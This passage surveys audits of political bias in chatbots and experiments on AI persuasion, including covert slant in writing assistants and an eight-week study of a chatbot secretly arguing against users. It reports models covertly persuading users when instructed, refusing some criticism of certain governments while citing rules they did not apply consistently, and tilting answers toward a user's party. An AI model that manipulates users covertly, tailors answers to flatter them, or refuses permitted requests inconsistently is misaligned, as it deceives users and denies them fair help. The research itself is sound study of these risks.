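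### Anthropic's Paired Prompts

In November 2025, Anthropic released an automated test called Paired Prompts, which anyone can download and run. Each pair consists of two requests on one topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy. The 1,350 pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then applies three criteria:

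- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, for example with a counterargument or a caveat.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

An invented pair about the minimum wage shows how these criteria differ.

| Request | Answer |
| --- | --- |
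| Argue for raising the minimum wage from $15 to $17 | A full-time worker on the minimum wage would earn about $4,200 more a year. Employers would also lose fewer staff to better-paid jobs, which would save them the cost of hiring and training replacements. |
| Argue against it | Some people worry that a higher minimum wage could affect jobs or prices. However, many economists think these concerns are exaggerated. |

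The model did not refuse either request. Only the second answer includes an opposing perspective, in the sentence that begins with "However". The pair fails on even-handedness because the first answer presents two specific arguments directly, while the second attributes vague worries to "some people" and then dismisses them.

Suppose the model had answered the second request like this: "A café with ten full-time workers on the minimum wage would have to find about $42,000 more a year. It could raise prices, cut hours or hire fewer people." The pair would now count as even-handed, although neither answer mentions the other side. A model can therefore score high on one criterion and low on the other. Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 percent of pairs but acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its answers.

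| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9 percent, compared with 3 to 5 percent for the Claude models and almost zero for Grok. GPT-5 ran without a system prompt and with little reasoning, so its score may not apply to ChatGPT. The test also focuses on US politics, weights every topic equally and ends after one answer.

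### When a company's own model does the grading

Anthropic used its own model to compare Claude with competing models, which could bias the results. The ranking does not appear to favor Claude, since Gemini and Grok scored slightly higher than both Claude models. Anthropic also repeated part of the grading with other models. For even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's grades matched GPT-5's on 92 percent of pairs and Opus 4.1's on 94 percent. Human raters in a similar evaluation agreed with one another 85 percent of the time.

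These figures are less impressive than they look, because most pairs pass. The six models' scores average about 90 percent. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent

of them. If the pairs in the cross-check had a similar pass rate, agreement of 92 percent is a little more than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The human raters may have judged a more evenly divided set, where chance agreement would be lower, so the comparison does not establish that models are better graders. It also leaves open whether Claude and GPT-5 share a slant, since two graders with the same blind spot will agree with each other.

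Anthropic reports in an appendix that the two graders, Claude and GPT-5, differed most on Llama 4 in a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex, or in which one side got clearly better arguments. Claude marked such pairs as failures. Claude's stricter reading fits Anthropic's definition better, but Llama's score of 66 percent depends partly on the grader. The cross-checks rebut the charge that Claude simply favoured Claude models, but they don't show whether small differences are real, such as Gemini's three-point lead over Sonnet 4.5.

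Scores have since risen close to the maximum. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported 99 percent for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that score. It ran its own 36 prompt pairs on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and a judge from outside Anthropic rated 34 to 36 of them even-handed.

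Thirty-six pairs are too few to confirm a score of 99 percent. A model with a true score of 95 percent would still pass all 36 about 16 percent of the time. If several models really score 99 percent, the test can't be used to rank them, and developers will need harder pairs or different criteria.

### OpenAI's test with loaded questions

A month before Anthropic released its test, OpenAI described a different one in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that range from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, for example, the neutral version is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal version includes an objection to "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative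 version includes a claim that the country is being invaded.

GPT-5 grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side more than the other when the user didn't ask for that;
- refusing to answer without good reason.

The worst-case scores for OpenAI's older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Even the sample answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions caused little bias, while charged ones caused a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions had a stronger effect than charged conservative ones. Paired Prompts would probably not detect much of this bias. If a model wrote equally good paragraphs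 agreeing with an angry liberal and an angry conservative, the pair could count as even-handed, but both answers would score badly on OpenAI's test.

OpenAI also applied its grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of answers showed signs of political bias. Most of those answers had nothing to do with politics, so a more useful measure is the share of political answers that showed bias. If politics comes up as often in ChatGPT as in US conversations with Claude, 0.01 percent of all answers is roughly one in 575 political answers. That rate is still low, but it depends on OpenAI's own definition and grader, and the company reported no check with another company's model.

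### Asking readers, and the *Washington Post*'s test

Researchers can also ask readers whether they notice a slant. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College, Andrew Hall of Stanford and colleagues collected AI answers to more than two dozen political questions and asked a nationally representative sample of 10,000 Americans whether the answers seemed slanted. People preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's views (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*).

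Ratings of perceived slant don't depend on a developer's definition of balance, and they come close to measuring the equal approval that Stray proposes. But readers can't object to the omission of a fact they don't know, and they may see slant in an accurate answer. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focused on accuracy appeared biased because the facts favoured one side.

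Schaul, a reporter at the *Washington Post*, asked six models Westwood's questions in June 2026. Schaul read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. To check for consistency, the *Post* asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model classify the answers. The model's classifications matched Schaul's in 98 percent of cases.

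The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. For example, it endorsed higher taxes on the wealthy and abolishing the electoral college. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93 percent of the time. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, leaned left far more often than right.

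OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context. The objection is serious because the *Post* used the API and limited answers to 30 words. Gemini usually included both sides within that limit, so the limit doesn't force a model to take sides. But it does test which argument a model keeps when it has to drop something, and GPT-5.5 might have added the other side in a longer answer. Including both sides is also not always good. For example, Gemini gave arguments for and against using the US military to conquer territory for resources.

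### Nearly 150,000 texts on Swedish politics

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing tasks before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. Most of the 107 issues, such as whether Sweden should adopt the euro, came from questionnaires that match voters with parties. The researchers combined each issue with 77 tasks, such as an essay or a social media post, and three framings (neutral, for and against). They sent the six models a total of 148,302 requests, all in Swedish and through an API.

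Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the texts into five categories, from entirely for a proposal (+2) to entirely against it (−2), and the researchers averaged the scores. On introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts entirely for, one mostly for, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its position was

(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok also took harder positions on migration and crime. For example, it scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged −0.03. OpenAI's model was the most cautious. With the neutral framing, at least half of its texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 issues, compared with nine for Grok.

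However, the neutral framing was not entirely neutral, because it dropped phrases such as "is a good idea" but kept the wording of the proposal. A model might still be asked for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. No model wrote mostly negative texts on any issue under this framing, which suggests that the models were partly following the wording. The results on gender also suggest this. The five models other than Grok supported a third legal gender, but they also supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which would move the law in the opposite direction. Grok's answers are better evidence of a slant, because it opposed a third legal gender and supported the repeal.

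The researchers also measured how far each model's positions were from those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The measure favours moderate parties. Parties' positions are scored ±1 or ±2, so a model that is always neutral (0) is 1 point from a party that mildly agrees or disagrees and 2 points from one that strongly agrees or disagrees. A model could therefore be closest to a party just because that party rarely takes strong positions.

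Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that no model consistently favoured a party, and presents its results as reassuring. But a model can average near the middle while taking strong positions that cancel out. Also, two people have not finished checking a sample of 540 of the automatic classifications.

### Which leaders a model will criticise

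Tests of balance can also compare how models treat different governments, rather than left and right. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* Its researchers sent ten models the same requests about five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The study collected 13,524 answers to seven kinds of request. Its automatic classification of refusals was 97 percent accurate when checked against human judgments.

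When the researchers requested a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14 percent of the time for the permissive group and 34 percent for the restrictive group. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 and 59 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick 0 and 30 percent, while Grok 4 Fast never refused. (For several other models, the report's text and one of its tables give conflicting rates, apparently because someone mixed up the labels.)

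Sonnet 4.5 made a flyer against Donald Trump in all five attempts but did not make one against Xi Jinping in any. It sometimes justified such refusals by citing a rule against targeting any political leader, which it evidently did not follow. The same model scored 94 percent for even-handedness in Paired Prompts. These results are compatible because Paired Prompts mostly compares the two sides of American politics and gives little information about how a model treats Thailand or China.

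The Board can't say what causes the difference. Local laws are one possibility, and some refusals cited them, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. Taiwan is a counterexample, because it has strong protections for speech, yet Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of the requests about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places. Perhaps the models avoid topics that are treated as sensitive in the training data or by the developer, regardless of local law.

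All the requests were in English, but the language of a request can also affect the answer. The Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on how one defines democracy.

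### Princeton's test with real users' accounts

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) tested what happens when a chatbot has information about the user, which none of the audits above shows. Between 31 October and 3 November, just before the US midterm elections, 160 people in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent political questions from their own ChatGPT accounts. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and voting advice.

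ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so a difference between one answer with memory and one without could be due to chance. The researchers therefore sent every question four times from each account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two judge models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on. Suppose one user's answers got these ratings:

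| Setting | First answer | Second answer | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory off | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Memory on | +2 | +2 | +2 |

The two answers without memory are 1 point apart, which can only be due to chance. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives gaps of 2, 2, 1 and 1, an average of 1.5. The extra 0.5 points are the estimated effect of memory. One user's answers are weak evidence, but the chance differences average out over many users and questions.

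In the real data, the extra gap was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. A larger gap doesn't show which way the answers moved, and it could arise just because memory makes answers more variable, so the researchers also measured direction. In the example, memory moved the average 1.5 points toward the Republicans, which is toward the user's own side for a Republican and away from it for a Democrat. Across all participants, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party.

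The effect is small, at about 0.08 points, which is equivalent to one answer in 12 moving by a single point. The evidence for its direction (p < 0.05) is weaker than the evidence that memory changes the answers at all (p < 0.001). The judges found an explicit recommendation in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

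The result fits Tam's suggestion that a model might infer a user's party and tilt its answers to match. But some of the shift may only reflect what is relevant to the user. If someone has often asked ChatGPT about running a small business, an answer about the candidates' tax plans is useful, even if it makes one party look better. Fisher and colleagues would count answers that mirror the user as one approximation of neutrality, but two neighbours who ask the same question might then get different impressions of the same candidate.

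The findings are preliminary, and CITP warns that the numbers may change. The participants were volunteers who sent questions written by political scientists. Still, this is the most realistic of the audits because it used the product itself, with real users' histories.

### Why a model can pass one test and fail another

OpenAI's model gave the most one-sided answers in the *Washington Post*'s test and the most balanced ones in the Swedish study. Gemini gave both sides almost every time in the *Post*'s test, but on 27 issues in the Swedish study, at least half of its texts were entirely supportive. The studies could both be right because they tested the models differently. The *Post* asked for 30 words in English about American disputes, while the Swedish texts could be several hundred words long and included essays, speeches and manifestos. The studies also used different versions of Gemini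 and possibly of OpenAI's model.

A model can be balanced and still get facts wrong. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90 percent failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. The 90 percent figure is a poor measure of slant, because one weak source was enough for an answer to fail. The factual errors might not lower a model's score for even-handedness if they were equally common on both sides.

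| Test | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paired Prompts | People on opposing sides get equally good help | Slant in answers to neutral questions |
| OpenAI's evaluation | Loaded questions don't produce loaded answers | Slant that the grader shares |
| Perceived-slant ratings | Readers don't notice a tilt | Omissions that readers can't detect |
| *Washington Post* | Both sides appear even in a very short answer | What the model would add with more space |
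| Swedish writing tasks | The model has no consistent stance across many kinds of text | Opposite slants that cancel out in an average |
| Oversight Board | The model is equally willing to criticise different governments | Differences in the quality of the criticism |
| Princeton | Memory doesn't tilt answers toward the user's party | Slant that is the same with and without memory |

An assessor should start from how people will use the model. A newspaper that wants neutral summaries could give the model articles from both sides and check what the summaries leave out, since it would learn little from a test of persuasive essays. For a chatbot with memory, the assessor needs accounts with a history and at least two answers per setting. In either case, publishing the requests, the grader's instructions and a sample of the answers lets people who define balance differently rescore those answers.

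## Judging how far slanted text changes minds

The methods that make a model balanced can also make it favour a side, because whoever writes the system prompt or chooses the training data decides what the model is steered toward. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, use the episode to introduce the wider worry that a company could steer its users' beliefs deliberately and much more subtly. If Tam is right that balanced training mostly hides partisan arguments, the company might not even have to teach them to the model.

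Slanted text can be openly one-sided or presented as neutral. Someone who asks for the case against a tax expects a one-sided answer, while someone who asks what the tax would do expects a fair one. Readers may resist covert slant less, but it has to stay subtle, so it usually contains less argument. Results for one kind therefore may not apply to the other.

### Open argument, measured in points

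The largest experiments on open argument involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had people rate their agreement with statements on an issue from 0 to 100, discuss it for about nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rate the statements again. The effect is the gap between these people's average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and it averaged 9.4 points.

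The researchers also varied how they built and instructed the models.

| Change | Effect without it | Points added | Relative gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion scoring, open models | 7.3 points | 2.3 | 32% |
| Persuasion scoring, commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.6 | 6% |
| Prompt that asks for facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 10.6 points | 1.6 | 15% |
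| Tailoring arguments to the person | 8.5 points | 0.4 | 5% |

In persuasion scoring, a form of post-training, a second model learns to predict which of several candidate replies will most shift a person's opinion, and the system sends that reply.

According to the paper's summary, post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51 percent. This is a relative gain, not the share of people who changed their minds. The figure probably refers to a small Llama model, whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. If people in the control group average 50 out of 100, those who talk to the original model would average 56, and those who talk to the improved one would average 59.

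Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude that post-training and prompting matter more than personalisation or size. The evidence on personalisation is clear, since no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. The conclusion about size depends on how much larger the model is. A tenfold increase in computing power added less than the best prompt did, but the models spanned more than four such increases, which together correspond to over 6 points. Their conclusion is more convincing as a forecast, because writing a new prompt is far cheaper than another tenfold increase in computing power.

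The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Of eight strategies for arguing, presenting facts and evidence worked best, and each additional checkable claim went with a gain of 0.3 points. (The researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself, so other differences between the strategies may explain part of this.)

When the chatbots made more claims, they also made more errors. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81 percent of them accurate. On a subset, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 percent of claims accurate with the prompt that asked for facts and 78 percent with other prompts. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30 percent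 of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, points out that accurate claims can also mislead by omission (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). An assessor who only checks facts will therefore miss some of the most persuasive slant, as in the earlier example of the school phone ban.

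A conversation shifted opinions about 3 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the set-up.

### Voters and petitions

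Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments before three national elections and published them in *Nature* in 2025. Waldron reports that in the United States, where more than 2,300 people took part two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. Science in Poland reports that here, also, facts mattered, and the effect in Canada fell by more than half when the model couldn't cite them.

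Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the US effect remained a month later. The larger US shift was roughly four times the effect of political adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. That comparison is between separate studies and doesn't account for how many people each method reaches. A television advert reaches people who would never discuss Harris with a chatbot. A 3.9-point shift in how people rate a candidate also doesn't mean a 3.9-point shift in votes, since someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 will probably still vote for the other side. According to Nature Asia, the participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them.

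Changing an opinion is different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The petitions covered subjects from nuclear weapons to animal welfare. A control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling, with an AI. The two experiments had 14,779 participants in total.

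The persuasive conversations increased the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Unlike points on the opinion scales, these are shares of people, so about 20 more people in every 100 signed in the second experiment. In the first, people also donated about 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

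The strategy that presented facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found no correlation between a chatbot version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but with only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, they could easily have missed a moderate one. The better evidence is that opinions shifted mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who did. A test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot's ability to mobilise people who already agree.

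Signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers asked paid participants to sign right after the conversation. The result doesn't show that a chatbot could get someone to do something harder a week later, such as join a protest.

### Slant in writing assistants

Research on covert slant began with tools that suggest how to finish a sentence. Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch, published as *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those whose AI assistant favoured one answer were twice as likely to agree with it in their paragraph as people who wrote without AI, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

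Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published a larger follow-up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. It had two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing and could accept them with a key press. Others wrote without help, and a third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

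The suggestions moved people's views by nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with writing without them. That scale is four points wide, so the shift equals roughly 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This is slightly more than the average effect of open argument in the UK experiments. The issues and samples differ too much for a precise comparison, but subtle suggestions can evidently have a large effect.

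The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so the act of writing seems to matter. People may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or adjust them to match. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. About 30 percent of participants who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their views shifted too.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Views again moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's didn't. Few people noticed, and about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned some participants about the bias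 before they started and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

Both experiments used old models and measured only short-term effects. Newer assistants can adapt to a user's style, which might make slant harder to spot. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites research suggesting that people feel more in control when suggestions reflect their own voice. If so, better imitation could make a slanted suggestion feel more like the user's own thought, but neither experiment tested this.

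### Chatbots with a hidden lean

A chatbot can be slanted in the same way. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 Americans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which. Participants asked it about two obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. They also took the role of a mayor and used the chatbot's advice to divide money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare.

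Participants' budgets shifted toward the chatbot's political slant, even when participants belonged to the other party. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. On the obscure topics, the slanted versions moved opinions significantly more than the neutral one in five of eight comparisons.

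The slanted and neutral versions used much the same persuasion techniques and differed mainly in which aspects of the budget they emphasised. The conservative version had more about safety, for example, so replacing loaded words wouldn't remove its slant.

In a study by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 54 percent of the participants who used a slanted chatbot and gave a clear answer recognised its bias. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many users of the neutral version also called it biased. Recognising the slant didn't detectably reduce its effect, although the groups were small. People who said they knew more about AI than most were somewhat less affected, but only in a few of the comparisons. Knowledge may not be the cause, because it wasn't randomly assigned.

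Together with the failed warnings for writing assistants, this suggests that awareness offers weak protection. But a "light-touch" lesson in AI literacy helps protect against political persuasion, according to the title of a 2026 paper by Orchinik and Rand that Velez and colleagues cite. Teaching people how AI persuades may work better than telling them that a particular tool is biased.

Even the neutral version moved both parties in a liberal direction on the topics that liberals usually support. People can change their minds after a balanced discussion, so an experiment needs a comparison group. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a study of 83 people. After talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent of those who talked to a balanced one, so only the 28-point difference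 is evidence of the slant's effect.

### Eight weeks of ordinary use

All these experiments guaranteed that people encountered the slanted text. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a chatbot app with web search and voice input and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of getting used to the app, 3,160 people entered the experiment in August 2026.

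One group used a version of the app instructed to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used an unmodified version. At the end, some people in these groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their position.

| What the chatbot did | Comparison | Shift in views (standard deviations) |
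| --- | --- | --- |
| Argued covertly for eight weeks | Unmodified chatbot | 0.034 |
| The same, for people it reached | Unmodified chatbot | 0.068 |
| Argued openly in one conversation | Chat about autumn | 0.36 |

Covert persuasion had an effect of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.49 points for the open conversation. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a hypothetical ballot. The open conversation shifted 21 percent of votes. They estimated that covert persuasion shifted 1 percent, but the true figure could be zero.

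Weak reach is one reason for the difference. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. This was despite the researchers' efforts to create openings, such as adding an economic story to everyone's daily news. The second row of the table adjusts for reach by dividing the average effect by the 51 percentage points by which the covert instructions raised the share of people who received a persuasive conversation:

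0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

(The published 0.068 uses unrounded numbers.) Even people whom the chatbot reached therefore moved about a fifth as much as those in the open conversation. The covert messages contained a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Timing also explains part of the gap. The researchers measured the open effect immediately, while many covert messages were weeks old by the time of the final survey. In the UK experiments, about 40 percent of the effect remained after a month. If the same applied here, the open effect would fall from 0.36 to about 0.14, roughly twice the effect of covert messages on the people they reached. This rough estimate suggests that covert persuasion is not as weak as the headline ten-to-one comparison implies.

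A smaller test on the same app may be more relevant to slanted answers. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favourable account and others a balanced one. The favourable account moved views by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. Slant had a larger effect when people were discussing the subject than when the chatbot had to insert it into conversations about other subjects, so an assessor should look first at the questions users already ask.

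Participants in the covert group partly noticed the persuasion. They rated how much the chatbot tried to persuade them 0.13 points higher, out of 5, than users of the unmodified chatbot did, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would risk losing customers this way. But the differences are small, and the covert group trusted and used the chatbot about as much as the others did.

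### From a conversation to an election

A rough estimate of the effect on a population multiplies three numbers:

average shift = share of people reached × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose 5 percent of voters have a persuasive conversation, it moves them 10 points, and 40 percent of that shift lasts until election day. The average shift across all voters is 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 points out of 100. Experiments have measured the initial shift well and how much of it lasts in a few cases, but the share of voters who have such a conversation is the least certain of the three numbers.

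Few conversations concern elections. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that 0.51 percent of US conversations with Claude, about 1 in 200, were about elections in the last week of September 2026. People who follow politics closely probably have most of these conversations, and their views tend to be the hardest to change. Most experiments recruited people who take surveys for money. On the survey site Prolific, a single open conversation about basic income moved views by 0.56 to 0.82 standard deviations, depending on the model, compared with 0.36 among the registered voters. The two tests weren't identical, but the difference is a reason to be cautious about results from Prolific alone.

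Vargiu and Nai note that the experiments leave out the competing messages voters hear from campaigns, friends and the news. Those messages could cancel out a chatbot's influence, especially if different chatbots favoured different sides. A popular assistant with a consistent slant would be more worrying, because it would push all its users in the same direction. Mor Naaman, who worked on the writing-assistant experiments, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election.

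Human persuaders face the same problem of reach. Research by Schoenegger and colleagues, cited in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), found that chatbots were often more persuasive than people who had a financial incentive to persuade. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues reviewed other experiments on petitions and found that their effects matched or exceeded many from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though they caution that the studies vary widely. A canvasser can also approach people who have no interest in talking about politics, while a chatbot usually has to wait for the user to start.

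Of these studies, the eight-week experiment comes closest to field evidence from the 2026 midterms. It ran during the campaign but ended a month before election day, and it measured views on a policy rather than votes. About 0.7 percent of the conversations on the app were about the midterms. Princeton's pre-election test of ChatGPT measured slant in the answers but not whether the answers changed anyone's mind.

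### What providers can limit

Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on political persuasion, described earlier, leave a lot of room for developers who build on their models. In March 2026, researchers instructed Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to persuade people to sign petitions without revealing that aim. The models evidently complied, with broadly similar results. Velez and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 and a DeepSeek model for their covert arguments.

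None of these experiments compared a model with and without its provider's rules, so they can't show how much persuasion the rules prevent. Rules for commercial chatbots also don't stop anyone from using an open model. After persuasion scoring, the small Llama model, with 8 billion weights, was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

A model can also become more persuasive without anyone intending it. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI presumably didn't intend to make it better at political argument. Running the same persuasion test before each release would reveal such changes.

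Vargiu and Nai expect future campaign rules to require companies to disclose what they trained a model to do and to tell users when they are talking to an AI. Telling users may not reduce persuasion much, since people in the UK experiments knew they were talking to an AI and still changed their views. Waldron also describes a study in which AI arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even among people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to matter more than who makes them.

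Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits, because a chatbot's slant can persuade people only if it appears in what the chatbot writes. Auditors could send the same questions every week and look for sudden changes in the answers. This would work best for a public chatbot that gives everyone similar answers. For a writing assistant inside a private company's software, or a chatbot that adapts to each user, auditors would need access to the product or volunteers willing to share their conversations.

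## Recognising text that impersonates a real person

An impersonating message works only if the reader believes that a particular person wrote it, so the reader can check whether that person did. Checking authorship is less useful against slanted text, which can persuade even people who know that an AI wrote it.

### What an impersonating message has to get right

Suppose Tom, who pays a company's bills, gets an email that seems to come from his manager, Leila, with a request to pay a supplier today using new bank details.

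| What has to fit | What could give the message away |
| --- | --- |
| Wording | Leila never writes "kindly" |
| Personality | She usually explains her reasons, and this email gives none |
| Known facts | The company paid this supplier last week |
| Channel | The address differs from hers by one letter |
| Request | She has never sent bank details by email |

If an impostor has broken into Leila's account, the message comes through the right channel, and Tom may pay little attention to the wording. A new employee who has never met Leila couldn't judge whether the wording or personality was hers. So a message might fool strangers but not acquaintances, or fool both and still fail a forensic comparison with Leila's real emails.

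### How well friends recognise one another

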